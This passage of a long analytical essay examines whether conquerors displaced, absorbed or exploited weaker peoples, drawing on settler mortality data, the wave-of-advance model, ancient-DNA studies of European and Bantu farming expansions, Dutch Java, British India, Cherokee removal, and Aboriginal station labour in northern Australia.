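Being able to leave makes people harder to exploit but also easier to expel, because people with somewhere to go are more likely to leave than to keep fighting. In the Amazon, the winners did not want the losers' land, so fleeing did the losers little harm. Where the winners do want the land, as settlers did in the eastern woodlands of North America (which Carneiro also counts as open country), the same freedom to move makes the losers easier to displace.

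### Who survives contact

Where European diseases killed most of the inhabitants, colonists had fewer people to put to work and met less resistance when they took the land. These diseases could make a dense population sparse within a few decades, so population figures for 1500 do not always describe the societies that colonists were dealing with fifty years later.

In other places, disease killed the Europeans. Johnson's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) gives figures for West Africa, which Europeans called the "White Man's Grave". Of the 44 Europeans on Mungo Park's expedition of 1805, 39 died. Soldiers stationed in Freetown between 1813 and 1817 died at an average rate of 483 per 1,000. Malaria and yellow fever were the main killers, and local people died of them far less often than new arrivals. Panama was almost as bad. The French company that began digging a canal there in 1881 had lost an estimated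 22,000 workers by 1889, about 5,000 of them French, and collapsed.

Europeans who wanted something from such places could not easily go there and produce it themselves. Most slave traders in West Africa spent as little time on land as they could. They could take captives away because African sellers brought them to the coast, and the population there was dense enough to make the trade profitable.

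In a much-cited 2001 article, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used statistics on settler deaths to argue that Europeans set up small extractive regimes where many settlers would have died, but settled and built institutions that protected property where they could expect to live. In their account, those early institutions shaped later ones, so countries that were deadlier for Europeans are poorer today.

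The mortality figures behind this argument are too weak to support it. The economist David Albouy objected in 2012 that more than half of the countries in the sample had been assigned rates from other countries, and that the data mixed soldiers on campaign with soldiers in barracks and with labourers. With corrections, the link between settler deaths and institutions became unreliable. Acemoglu and his co-authors replied that year with further checks, which Johnson regards as confirming the original result.

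The dispute matters less for the narrower claim that disease kept Europeans from settling in some places. The Freetown death rate, near one in two, may be a poor estimate of what a farming family would have faced, but even half that rate would deter most families. The effects of disease and population density are harder to separate. Malaria and yellow fever were endemic in many of the most densely populated regions, so comparing colonies can't easily show whether settlers stayed away because the land was full or because they expected to die.

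### Scarce labour or plentiful people?

The argument from density, in which Acemoglu and colleagues link forced labour to a large supply of workers, seems to contradict Domar. He linked it to a shortage, and the data from Bohemia and Estonia support him.

Domar's argument and *Reversal of Fortune* concern different choices. Domar's landowners already have peasants and choose between using force and paying wages. Wages rise when workers are few, which makes force more attractive. The Europeans in *Reversal of Fortune* choose between living off the inhabitants and settling the land themselves. A larger population makes living off the inhabitants more profitable and settlement harder.

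In the earlier example, a family forced to work brings in 25 sacks of grain a year after upkeep and enforcement, and removing a family costs 15. Suppose also that settlers would get 1,000 sacks a year from the whole territory, and that ruling it as a colony of forced workers requires a garrison and officials costing 300 sacks, however many people live there.

| | 20 families | 200 families |
|---|---|---|
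| **Forcing them to work** | 20 × 25 − 300 = 200 sacks | 200 × 25 − 300 = 4,700 sacks |
| **Removing them and settling** | 1,000 − 20 × 15 = 700 sacks | 1,000 − 200 × 15 = a loss of 2,000 sacks |

The conqueror does better to clear the land if 20 families live there, and far better to keep the people if there are 200 families. The two choices are equally good for him at about 33 families.

Domar's comparison applies later, once the conqueror has kept the people and must decide whether to continue forcing them to work or collect rent and taxes instead. Acemoglu and colleagues count both heavy taxation and forced labour as extraction, so their dense colonies include places where most people were legally free.

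The Atlantic slave trade involved both mechanisms. American planters had land but too few workers, which is Domar's explanation for forced labour. They bought enslaved people from Africa, where there were enough people to make slaving profitable.

### Whether the weaker side can supply what the winners want

Each of these features changes what a conqueror stands to gain or lose from each option. Dense populations offer more labour and are harder to remove. Grain makes tribute easier to collect, and open country makes workers harder to guard. Disease can kill the inhabitants, or the settlers who would have replaced them. The view completes the argument from needs by explaining why a conqueror who needs workers may still not get them. The Spaniards at Buenos Aires badly needed workers but could not force the people there to work for them.

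The same features of a weaker society can lead to different outcomes depending on what the winners want, so this view is not a real rival to explanations based on the winners' aims. In Amazonian wars, for example, open forest let the losers keep their independence because the winners had no use for their land.

The Caribbean is harder to explain if population density decides the outcome. The islands were fairly densely populated in 1500, and much of their population died soon after Europeans arrived. Even after this loss, most became plantation colonies rather than colonies of European farmers like New England. Planters wanted to grow sugar and brought in enslaved Africans to do it. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the original dense population may have set the islands on an extractive path, or that soil and climate suited to sugar would have led there anyway. In either case, the planters'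 demand for forced labour did not depend on the islanders surviving.

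## What happened when farmers met hunter-gatherers

Farmers can displace foragers without intending to and without fighting them. As a farming population grows, some people in each generation move a short distance to clear their own fields. Over a hundred generations, these short moves can carry farmers across a continent, leaving the foragers in their path a small minority on land that used to be theirs.

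### The wave of advance

In the early 1970s the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza turned this idea into a model, the wave of advance. Farmers in the model multiply and move at random, and the edge of their territory advances at a steady speed:

v = 2√(aD)

Here v is the speed of the front in kilometres per year. The growth rate, a, is the fraction by which the farming population grows each year while land is still plentiful. The diffusivity, D, measures how quickly people spread out by moving home, in square kilometres per year.

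The formula comes from the outermost edge of the front, where farmers are so few that nothing slows their growth. If their density falls with distance x as e^(−sx), where a larger s means a sharper edge, growth raises the density at the rate a and movement raises it at the rate Ds². The edge then keeps its shape only if it advances at v = a/s + Ds. This speed is lowest when s = √(a/D), which gives 2√(aD). A population that starts from a compact homeland settles to this lowest speed.

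To see whether the model gives a realistic speed, Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, took values from anthropological studies of growth and movement. They put growth at 2.9 to 3.5 per cent a year and a generation, T, at 29 to 35 years. Their figure for mobility, m, is 900 to 2,200 square kilometres per generation. This is the average squared distance people move, so it corresponds to moves of roughly 30 to 47 kilometres. For movement in two dimensions, D = m/4T. The middle values give:

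D = 1,550 / (4 × 32) ≈ 12.1 square kilometres per year

v = 2√(0.032 × 12.1) ≈ 1.2 kilometres per year

The full ranges give speeds from about 0.9 to 1.6 kilometres a year. The simple formula overestimates the speed because it ignores the years children spend with their parents before they move. Dividing by 1 + aT/2, or about 1.5, corrects for this delay and lowers the prediction to between 0.6 and 1.1 kilometres a year. Pinhasi and colleagues estimated the real speed at 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year, using radiocarbon dates from 735 early farming sites. Farming took more than 3,000 years to spread from the Near East to north-west Europe.

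The match is encouraging because the values for growth and movement did not come from the European sites. By contrast, Davison, Dolukhanov and colleagues, in *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic*, chose their diffusivity to produce one kilometre a year, so their model cannot confirm that speed. They also point out that this speed is an average and that the pace varied widely. Farming moved at 4 to 6 kilometres a year along the Danube and Rhine and about 10 along Mediterranean coasts, and it stopped for around a thousand years before it reached Britain and Denmark.

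Even a good match does not prove that farmers migrated, because foragers might have learned to farm from their neighbours. In the simulations in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025), realistic amounts of learning and intermarriage barely changed the speed at which farming spread.

The number of people the land can feed largely decides who is in the majority once the front has passed, although it does not appear in the formula. Davison and colleagues use a figure of 7 foragers per 100 square kilometres of temperate forest, and 50 times as many farmers. A village of 100 farmers would then occupy about 29 square kilometres, which would feed two foragers. Forcing those two to work would have added very little to the village's labour, even if the farmers had been short of workers.

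### Ancient DNA from Europe

Europe's first farmers came from western Anatolia and the Aegean. Their DNA differed clearly from that of European foragers, so geneticists can estimate how much of a skeleton's ancestry came from each group. According to *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene*, Anatolian farmers contributed between 40 and 98 per cent of ancestry across 94 groups, comprising 657 people who lived between about 6000 and 1900 BC.

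The share was near the top of that range among the first farmers of central Europe (about 5500 to 5000 BC). *Social and genetic diversity in first farmers of central Europe* (Gelabert, Bickle and colleagues, 2024) added 250 people to the record. Foragers supplied about 4.5 per cent of the ancestry of farmers in Austria and Slovakia, and 11 per cent in eastern Hungary. Much of this mixing had happened about 400 to 500 years earlier, before these farming cultures took shape.

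A few families had closer ties to foragers. At one Hungarian settlement, a father, son and daughter had 26 to 36 per cent forager ancestry. The daughter's grave held many goods that were rare elsewhere on the site, so forager ancestry did not always mean a poor burial there.

The genetic break between foragers and farmers was sharper in Britain. *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Brace, Diekmann and colleagues, 2019) compared 6 foragers with 67 people from the farming period, which began there around 4000 BC. On average, the farmers had about 74 per cent Anatolian and Aegean ancestry. Their ancestors had acquired most of the remaining quarter on the continent, so it does not show that British foragers survived in similar proportions. Brace and colleagues found clear signs of recent mixing only in western Scotland, where two people from one cave had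 forager ancestors about four generations back.

The same distinction matters in Denmark. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) covers 7,300 years of prehistory using 100 skeletons. When farmers arrived around 3900 BC, ancestry, diet and vegetation all changed abruptly. The early farmers had 10 to 35 per cent forager ancestry, which is high for Europe, but Danish foragers contributed less than about 10 per cent, and only to some of the people sampled. One man, from Dragsholm, had entirely local forager ancestry but ate like a farmer and was buried with farmers' goods. Foragers could therefore join the newcomers, though few can have done so and left descendants.

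LaPolice and colleagues used 618 early European genomes to estimate how rarely foragers joined the farmers. In their simplest model, the farmers' share of ancestry falls below half if every ten farmers convert about one forager to farming per generation. This low rate is enough because foragers who start farming at the advancing edge of farming have descendants who multiply as it spreads. Their fuller model reproduces the observed ancestry only if almost everyone chooses partners from their own group and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converts a forager in any year.

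This suggests that farmers displaced foragers in much of Europe rather than absorbing them, but it does not explain how the foragers disappeared. They may have died in fighting or from disease, retreated to poorer land, or had fewer children. Allentoft and colleagues say they do not know what happened to the Danish foragers. Early farmers in central Europe committed massacres, including one at Schletz in Austria, but the victims there were other farmers.

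### Foragers who stayed

The first farmers in Europe settled mainly on fertile, easily worked soils, and foragers lived on around them for centuries. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* documents foragers with no farmer ancestry as late as 4300 BC, in a region where the two groups mixed repeatedly over three thousand years. As contact continued, forager ancestry rose again in many farming communities. At Niedertiefenbach in Germany, people who lived around 3300 BC had 34 to 58 per cent forager ancestry, according to *Admixture as a source for HLA variation in Neolithic European farming communities*. Farming societies were by then absorbing foragers whose ancestors had kept away from farmers for a thousand years or more. Brace and colleagues found no such rise in forager ancestry in Britain.

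Further east, foragers fared much better. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* describes a boundary from the Black Sea to the Baltic, with large changes in ancestry to its west. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* reports that people in the Baltic region took up farming gradually, with little or no genetic contribution from incoming farmers.

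The wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse were another exception. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) studied 112 people who lived in or near the area between 8500 and 1700 BC. Forager ancestry stayed at around half until about 2500 BC, about three thousand years longer than in most of Europe. The inhabitants kept hunting, fishing and gathering, and added some farming.

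The delta foragers' farmer ancestry came mainly through women. Olalde and colleagues could trace the paternal lines of 43 men from the early and middle farming period, and all 43 were forager lineages, while 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. Most likely, forager communities took in women from farming villages, who may have brought farming skills with them. We cannot tell from the genes whether these women came willingly. The foragers seem to have kept their territory largely because farmers had little use for a river delta, since early farming methods suited dry, fertile soil.

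They lost this protection around 2500 BC, when newcomers arrived whose ancestors included herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea. The newcomers replaced 82 to 87 per cent of the local ancestry. Their relatives crossed to Britain, where farmers had replaced the foragers 1,500 years earlier. Those farmers contributed at most 8 per cent of later people's ancestry. In Denmark, people of steppe descent also largely replaced the first farmers, about a thousand years after the farmers had arrived.

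These replacements are a problem for any rule that farmers displace foragers while only industrial powers exploit farmers. Britain's early farmers had fields and livestock, yet they disappeared almost as completely as the foragers before them. Allentoft and colleagues suggest that plague may have reduced the population of northern Europe before the newcomers came. If so, the newcomers may have found much empty land and few people to put to work.

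### The Bantu expansion

Africa had a farming expansion on a similar scale. People speaking Bantu languages began to spread from the borderlands of Nigeria and Cameroon around 4,000 to 5,000 years ago, and their descendants reached what is now South Africa by about 1,700 years ago. They covered roughly 4,500 kilometres in around 3,000 years, or about 1.5 kilometres a year. They grew crops such as yams and pearl millet, and later acquired iron tools and, in the east and south, cattle.

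*The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa* (Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues, 2024) analysed DNA from 1,763 people in 14 countries. Genetic diversity among Bantu speakers falls with distance from western Africa, as expected if small groups repeatedly split off and moved on. Bantu languages therefore spread largely because people moved, although the migrants also mixed with the people they met.

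How much farmers mixed with hunter-gatherers varied greatly. *Reconstructing Prehistoric African Population Structure* (Skoglund, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) compared ancient foragers from Malawi with the people who live there now and found almost no trace of the foragers' ancestry. In southern Africa, by contrast, around a fifth of the ancestry of Tswana and Xhosa speakers comes from the San, who were mostly foragers, and from related herding peoples. Xhosa speakers also adopted click consonants from these neighbours. The farmers in both regions had a shared origin and similar crops, but they replaced the local people in Malawi and partly merged with them in southern Africa.

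### Farmers who made use of foragers

In several places, farmers neither replaced the foragers nor merged with them, but relied on them for goods and work.

In the forests of the Congo basin, foragers such as the Mbuti and Efe have long had ties to particular farming families, and they often inherit these ties from their parents. The farmers want meat and honey from the forest, and help with clearing fields and harvesting. Meat is especially valuable because the tsetse fly makes it hard to keep cattle. In return, the foragers receive bananas, cassava, iron tools and tobacco. The Efe have got more than half their calories from farmed food.

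Observers disagree about who benefits. Farmers often speak of the foragers as their dependants and treat them as inferiors. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in *Wayward Servants* (1965) that villagers regarded the Mbuti as servants, while the Mbuti saw the village as one more place to collect food and went back to the forest when they tired of it. Turnbull's affection for the Mbuti probably biased his account. Still, workers who can leave are hard to exploit, and Carneiro used the same reasoning to explain why the Amazon had so few states. The farmers also had little reason to drive the Mbuti out, since they had plenty of forest for new fields and valued what the Mbuti brought from the rest of it.

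The San in Tswana chiefdoms, in what is now Botswana, had much less freedom. In the nineteenth century, Tswana nobles wanted ivory, skins and ostrich feathers to sell to traders, and San hunters could supply them. The nobles also needed people to tend their large herds at remote cattle posts on the edge of the Kalahari. Many San became hereditary servants, whom masters could pass on to their heirs and who usually worked for food and milk instead of wages. *The Politics of Slavery in Bechuanaland* (1988), by the historians Suzanne Miers and Michael Crowder, describes how British officials argued over the practice into the 1930s. This was exploitation in the full sense, because the herds depended on San labour.

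Other San communities lived further from the cattle posts and kept more of their independence, though anthropologists disagree about how much. Edwin Wilmsen argued that the San foragers of the twentieth century were largely an impoverished underclass marginalised by the regional economy. Richard Lee replied that some groups had lived mainly by their own hunting and gathering until recent decades. Both could be right about different places, since Tswana herders needed workers only where there was enough water for cattle.

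The Agta of eastern Luzon, in the Philippines, were more trading partners than servants to neighbouring farmers. They supplied game, fish and forest products such as rattan, and sometimes worked in the farmers' fields, in return for rice, maize and manufactured goods. The farmers mainly wanted protein, and found it easier to trade surplus starch for it than to hunt.

This exchange is probably very old. The Agta speak languages from the Austronesian family, which farmers brought to the Philippines thousands of years ago. The anthropologist Thomas Headland and the linguist Lawrence Reid (1989) took this as evidence of long and close contact. The exchange gave the Agta little security in the twentieth century, when loggers and migrant farmers who wanted the forest itself moved into their territory. Headland recorded a shrinking Agta population in the area where he worked.

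All three relationships fit the table of four cases reasonably well. The farmers wanted game, forest goods or labour, and they had little wish, or no means, to farm the land where the foragers lived. But these examples come from recent centuries, when anthropologists and officials could record them, and the demand for ivory and feathers came from world markets. Early European farmers left no record of what they wanted. We infer that they had no use for foragers' work from low population densities and how little the two groups mixed, so the European evidence fits the explanation from needs but does little to test it.

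### Do the first to change gain less each time?

The economist Robin Hanson drew a hopeful conclusion from these transitions in *History of Transition Inequality*, a 2008 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He looked at the lineages that led each transition and compared how much they came to outnumber everyone else.

- **The first animals.** A probably tiny lineage of multicellular organisms came to dominate life on Earth, in Hanson's view, though a reader objected that this is true only of the small part of life that people find interesting.
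- **The first humans.** At times, no more than a few thousand people were the ancestors of everyone now alive. Later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones.
- **The first farmers.** In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers supplied about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population and the previous inhabitants supplied the rest. Hanson thought the locals had copied the newcomers' techniques fast enough to survive.
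- **The first industrialists.** Western Europe had about 18 per cent of the world's people in 1500 and has about 4 per cent today. Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of people now living descend from the western Europeans of 1500, and put their gain in descendants at less than 2.5 times. (Half is nearer 2.8 times 18 per cent, but this makes little difference.)

Hanson inferred that first movers have gained a smaller advantage in each successive transition, and asked whether we dare hope that this will continue.

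Hanson's farming figure is too low for most of Europe. He wrote before geneticists had many ancient genomes, and his range resembles the estimates of about 20 to 65 per cent that Pinhasi and colleagues reported from the DNA of living people. Ancient DNA now shows that farmers supplied around 90 per cent or more of the ancestry of early farming communities in much of central Europe. In Britain they supplied about three-quarters, and most of the rest also came from elsewhere. Olalde and colleagues put the overall change in ancestry at 70 to 100 per cent. Hanson's range fits some places, such as the lower Rhine and Meuse. In Malawi, however, the newcomers supplied nearly all the ancestry. The ancient DNA does not test his figure for Bali.

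His explanation also fits poorly in western and central Europe, where LaPolice and colleagues estimate that very few foragers learned to farm from the newcomers. It does fit the Baltic, where farming spread slowly enough for local people to adopt it themselves.

With the corrected figure, farming looks much more like the earlier displacements in Hanson's list, and the claim of a steady decline depends mostly on the industrial case, which Hanson measures differently. For farming, he gives the newcomers' share of the later population, but for industry he gives the factor by which a group's share of humanity grew. If farmers had started as 2 per cent of a region's people and ended as 50 per cent, their share would have grown 25-fold. Hanson can therefore still say that industry brought its pioneers a smaller gain in descendants than farming did, but two transitions are not enough to establish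 a trend.

A reader of the post made a more basic objection, that what matters is inequality in power, not in numbers of descendants. Hanson noted that western Europeans had gained more in economic output than in population. Britain ruled India for generations but left few British descendants there, so the rulers gained almost nothing if gains are measured in descendants. Counting descendants can also make the weaker side look better off than it was. Today's Tswana speakers get a substantial share of their ancestry from San and related peoples, yet in the nineteenth century many San herded Tswana cattle as servants and could expect their children to do the same.

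## What colonial and industrial powers did when their needs differed or changed

The other half of the generalisation is that industrial powers kept the farming peoples they conquered and lived partly off their work. Java under Dutch rule fits this well, except that the Netherlands had hardly begun to industrialise when it started doing this.

### Living off farmers in Java and India

In the late 1820s Johannes van den Bosch, governor-general of the Dutch East Indies, wanted Java to grow more crops for sale in Europe. *The Demographic Effects of Colonialism* (de Zwart, Gallardo-Albarrán and Rijpma, 2022) reports that he argued peasants would not work for competitive wages because Java had plenty of productive land. Domar explained forced labour in much the same way 140 years later. Under van den Bosch's Cultivation System, villages had to use part of their land and labour to grow sugar, coffee,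 indigo and other crops for the government, which paid them well below the market price and took much of the money back as land tax.

The Dutch wanted crops from Javanese farmers and had no plan to replace those farmers with Dutch ones. Dell and Olken (2018), in *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy*, note that Europeans could not buy or rent land in the areas under the system. The government had too few officials to run the system, so it relied on Javanese nobles and village heads and gave them a share of the proceeds. Five of the nobles earned about 18,000 guilders a year each, while a rural labourer who worked every day of the year would have earned 73. Superiors could have a village head whipped if his village produced too little.

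Sugar production rose from 6,700 tonnes in 1831 to more than 100,000 tonnes a year in the late 1850s, according to VoxEU's *Demographic effects of colonialism*, and at its height the system involved over 70 per cent of Javanese households. The Dutch treasury depended on Javanese peasants continuing to work. In the 1850s the colony sent the Netherlands almost 4 per cent of Dutch GDP each year, which was more than half of Dutch government revenue by de Zwart and colleagues' figures and over a third by Dell and Olken's.

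It also killed many of them. De Zwart and his co-authors compared 16 provinces of Java year by year from 1834 to 1879, and found that more people died where the government called up more workers. In 1840, each additional 1,000 forced workers was associated with about 30 more deaths. To test whether forced labour was the cause, they predicted the government's demand for workers from world coffee and sugar prices, which deaths in one Javanese province could not affect, and still found the link. Many workers were underfed, and those who travelled between crowded plantations and their villages spread disease. They estimate that mortality in the late 1870s would have been 10 to 30 per cent higher if the system had not been gradually abolished.

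Java's population nevertheless grew. Dividing the total payments that de Zwart and colleagues list by the payments per head gives a population of about 5.8 million in the 1830s and 13.7 million in the 1870s for the areas they cover, though better counting must explain part of the rise. Dutch demand for labour left the Javanese in possession of their island but made each forced worker more likely to die.

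Britain also took much of its Indian empire before it industrialised, beginning with Bengal in 1757. Nogues-Marco's *Measuring Colonial Extraction* looks for the wealth India lost under the East India Company in three places: heavy land taxes, spending on the army and administration, and exports for which India received nothing in return. Around 1880, after the Crown had taken over from the Company, India's government paid Britain about £15 million a year, or about 18 per cent of British government revenue. Some of this covered the real costs of running the colony, whereas the Dutch could spend their whole surplus from Java at home. Few Britons settled in India. The 1901 census counted fewer than 200,000 Europeans among more than 290 million people.

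The colonial government needed Indians as taxpayers, but this gave little protection to any particular Indian, because a government that taxes such a large population loses only a small part of its revenue when a few million people die. More than five million people died in the famine of 1876–78, while the government kept relief spending low and let merchants go on exporting grain.

### South Africa and North America

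Settlers also took the land in South Africa, which makes Wright's contrast with North America a harder test. The Dutch East India Company founded Cape Town in 1652 and was bringing in slaves by sea within six years. *The economics of slavery in eighteenth century Cape Colony* (2014) finds that Domar's conditions, plentiful land and scarce labour, explain only part of how slavery developed there. Slavery began in the town, and settler farms later combined it with other kinds of labour. Many of the other workers were Khoikhoi herders who had lost their pastures to the farmers now employing them.

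The same farmers treated the San far more violently. San groups on the northern frontier raided livestock, and settlers sent armed parties against them. In a 1774 campaign, these parties killed about 500 San and captured about 240, mostly women and children, whom farmers put to work. The farmers wanted workers throughout, but they killed the people they thought too dangerous to hold.

Demand for African labour in South Africa rose sharply after prospectors found diamonds in 1867 and the goldfield near Johannesburg in 1886. Governments imposed taxes that Africans could pay only by earning cash, and in 1913 the Natives Land Act largely confined African landownership to about 7 per cent of the country. After the Boer War of 1899–1902, too few Africans would accept the wages on offer, so mine owners brought in more than 60,000 men from China.

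Africans made up about two-thirds of South Africa's population in 1911. In the United States, the 1900 census counted about 237,000 Native Americans among 76 million people, or 0.3 per cent. Wright's argument predicts this difference, but the settlers' needs may not be the only cause. Africans were more numerous to begin with and had more resistance to European diseases.

Changes within South Africa are more informative. From the 1950s, tractors and harvesters replaced many of the black workers and tenants who lived on white-owned farms. The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers and activists, estimated that more than a million black people had to leave those farms between 1960 and 1983. Many ended up in the "homelands", poor and crowded reserves with little work. The apartheid government also wanted fewer black residents in white areas, whether or not farmers needed them, but it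 had been much slower to clear people off the farms while farmers depended on their labour.

#### The Cherokee

Farming did not protect the Cherokee, who lived in Georgia and neighbouring states. By the 1820s they had ploughs, mills, a written constitution and a newspaper printed partly in their own script. An official count in 1835 found about 16,500 Cherokees, who held nearly 1,600 Black people as slaves. Georgia alone had more than half a million inhabitants, many of whom wanted Cherokee land for cotton or for the gold that prospectors had recently found there.

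Georgia gave the land to its own citizens by lottery. Wolfe points out that settlers often take land that native people have already improved, so the Cherokees' cleared fields probably made their territory more attractive. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The federal government still removed the Cherokees, under a treaty that only a small faction of them had signed, and in 1838 soldiers drove most of the nation west. A common estimate is that about 4,000 people died, though historians disagree about the number.

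Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, just as the Dutch were introducing the Cultivation System in Java. The conquered people were farmers in both places, and neither conqueror was yet an industrial country, so stages of development cannot explain why Native Americans had to leave while the Javanese had to stay and work. The conquerors' different needs can explain it. The planters of the American South wanted land and already had slaves to work it, while the Dutch wanted crops and had nobody else to grow them. But population size could also explain the difference, because Java had millions of people, too many for anyone to deport.

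### The Great Lakes after the fur trade

When we compare how different peoples were treated, other differences between them could always explain the result. Around the Great Lakes, the people and the place stayed the same while the newcomers' needs changed.

In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, French and British traders in North America wanted beaver pelts, and relied on Native people to trap the animals, prepare the skins and carry them to market. France had few colonists and also needed Native allies against Britain, so its officials gave them yearly gifts of gunpowder, cloth and tools. Once Britain had driven the French out, its commander, Jeffery Amherst, saw less reason to pay for Native friendship, and cut the gifts and the supply of powder. In 1763 the Odawa leader Pontiac and his allies rose and captured eight British forts. The British soon restored the gifts, and that autumn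 the king forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians. Amherst had underestimated how much Britain still needed peace with the Native nations.

American independence gave Britain a new reason to want Native nations' help. In the War of 1812, Native forces helped Britain capture Detroit and defend Canada. During the peace talks, British negotiators asked for a Native territory between Canada and the United States, but soon dropped the request. The treaty that took effect in 1815 still required the United States to restore the land and rights that Native nations had held in 1811. Britain never enforced this, and it did not go to war with the United States again.

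By then trappers had killed most of the beaver in the southern part of the region, and settlers were arriving in large numbers. The population of Ohio, Indiana, Illinois and Michigan grew from about 270,000 in 1810 to 2.9 million in 1840. In the 1795 Treaty of Greenville, the United States had recognised Native nations' right to keep the land they still held for as long as they wished. Officials later obtained that land through dozens of treaties, often by bribery, debt or threats. By the late 1840s the government had moved most of the Shawnee, Potawatomi, Miami and Wyandot west of the Mississippi. In 1838 an armed escort marched about 850 Potawatomi from Indiana to Kansas, and more than 40 of them died on the way.

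The Ojibwe, who lived further north, were more fortunate. Their land was poor for farming, and many of their white neighbours made money from trading with them. In 1850 officials tried to draw the Ojibwe of Wisconsin and Michigan west by moving the site of their treaty payments to Minnesota. About 400 Ojibwe died of disease, hunger and cold. Many white residents joined the Ojibwe in opposing removal, and the government gave up. In 1854 it agreed to permanent reservations in their homeland.

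The timing fits an explanation based on needs, but several things changed at once. Furs had become less valuable, land had become more valuable, and people had become easier to remove because they no longer had British weapons and support. All three changes favoured removal, so we cannot tell from this history how much each one mattered. The treaties did very little to slow the process at the time, but in the 1970s American courts began to enforce the hunting and fishing rights in some of them.

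### Wages and machines in northern Australia

Northern Australia offers better evidence, because officials counted the workers before and after employers stopped wanting them. Cattle companies occupied much of the Northern Territory and the neighbouring Kimberley from the 1880s and killed many of the Aboriginal people who resisted. The survivors stayed on their land and worked for the cattle stations. They knew the country and could track stray animals, and they left in the wet season, when the stations had little work.

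Few Aboriginal station workers received wages before the Second World War. According to *The 'freeing' of unfree labour* (Castle and Hagan, 2001), a government investigator concluded in 1945 that most of them differed from slaves only in having the right to quit. Many could not use that right, because the police helped to return runaways and the next employer was very far away. The war brought an alternative for a few years. The army and air force together employed more Aboriginal people than the cattle industry did, and paid them in cash. Some refused to go back to unpaid work afterwards.

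In 1965 the North Australian Workers' Union asked the federal wage tribunal to bring Aboriginal stockmen under the award, the legal minimum for the industry. Until then, stations in the Territory had to pay Aboriginal drovers only £3.3.3 a week, a fifth of what white drovers got, according to *Background to the case*. The tribunal agreed in March 1966, but the change did not take effect until December 1968. Employers had warned that they would dismiss people. *Waltzing Matilda and the Sunshine Harvester Factory*, a Fair Work Commission history of Australian wage cases, records the tribunal's estimate that about half of the 1,003 Aboriginal men on the Territory's stations might lose their jobs. The Gurindji strike began five months after the ruling, and the strikers soon cared more about recovering their land than about pay.

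Evictions followed, and some were brutal. In January 1969 the people of Christmas Creek station in the Kimberley were away on a holiday walk. *Where were the Aborigines?* (Wootten, 2016) describes how staff from another station loaded them onto trailers and left them without food beside a rising river at Fitzroy Crossing. Christmas Creek then told the government that it had discharged them permanently and would call the police if they returned. Wootten had been a junior lawyer for the employers in the wage case, but came to see the case very differently.

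#### How much was due to wages

Labour costs rose steeply. Skyring (2009) puts Aboriginal men's pay in the Kimberley at $6 to $20 a week just before the change. The award wage was about $39 to $41 a week, less $9.41 for food and lodging, so stations had to pay one and a half to five times as much.

The timing also points to wages. Castle and Hagan, who mainly blame machinery, date heavy investment in it from about 1959. If machines had been the main cause, many jobs should have gone before 1968. But Giese (1969), in *Employment and Economic Advancement for Aboriginals in the Northern Territory*, reported 955 Aboriginal men still employed on stations in 1968, including 37 of part-Aboriginal descent. This was only 5 to 8 per cent fewer than in 1965, depending on whether the 1965 count included men of part-Aboriginal descent. Smith (2003), in *Aboriginal Labour and the Pastoral Industry in the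 Kimberley Division*, reports that Kimberley stations were short of workers until 1968.

An incomplete survey from 1972 found that the number of Aboriginal men working on the Territory stations it covered had since fallen from 383 to 261, while the number of other men had risen from 168 to 279. Total employment hardly changed, falling from 551 to 540. Some of the newcomers may have had skills that the new equipment required, such as flying a helicopter, but if machines had simply replaced workers, the total would have fallen much further. A government committee had also found in 1971 that station owners were replacing Aboriginal workers with white ones because of the award.

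#### How much was due to machines

Over a longer period, machinery mattered more. Victoria River Downs, one of the largest stations, spent about £800,000 on improvements in the four or five years before the hearing. Fences, trap yards and wells that drew the cattle to one place halved the number of workers needed for mustering. An employers' representative told the tribunal that employers were working towards "a minimum of any type of labour". By 1968, 76 per cent of cattle being moved travelled at least part of the way by lorry, and drovers had little work left.

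Stations had other reasons to cut back in the 1970s. Smith lists a worldwide fall in beef prices and the concentration of ownership, and an article on APO, an Australian policy website, adds a severe drought. Skyring argues that Kimberley stations had relied on three subsidies that all ended within a few years: cheap labour, pension money they kept that was meant for elderly Aboriginal residents, and very low rents, which the state raised by 300 per cent in 1969.

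On this evidence, higher wages caused most of the job losses in the first few years, and machinery and falling beef prices would have ended many of the same jobs within a decade or so. The losses can't be divided exactly between these causes, partly because the causes were linked. Wootten recalls the owners saying that if they had to pay everyone award rates, they would speed up the investment that let them manage with fewer people.

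The change in pay also gave stations a reason to send workers' families away. Under the old system, a station gave meagre support to a whole community in return for the labour of some of its members. Once it had to pay each worker a full wage, supporting everyone else in the camp was only an expense. Some stations in the East Kimberley tried to keep the workers they wanted while telling their relatives to leave. Many of these workers left with their families, according to AustLit (1989).

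Aboriginal people who lost their jobs ended up in crowded town reserves or on government settlements, and many came to depend on benefits. This marginalisation was milder than what their great-grandparents had faced when the cattle companies first arrived. They were now citizens who could vote and claim unemployment pay, and by 1981 Aboriginal people had acquired about 30 per cent of the Territory's land, mostly under a 1976 act. They owed these gains to their own campaigns and to changed opinion in the rest of Australia. The cattle stations no longer needed their labour, and the act did not let them claim land the stations leased.

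### Workers who could be used up

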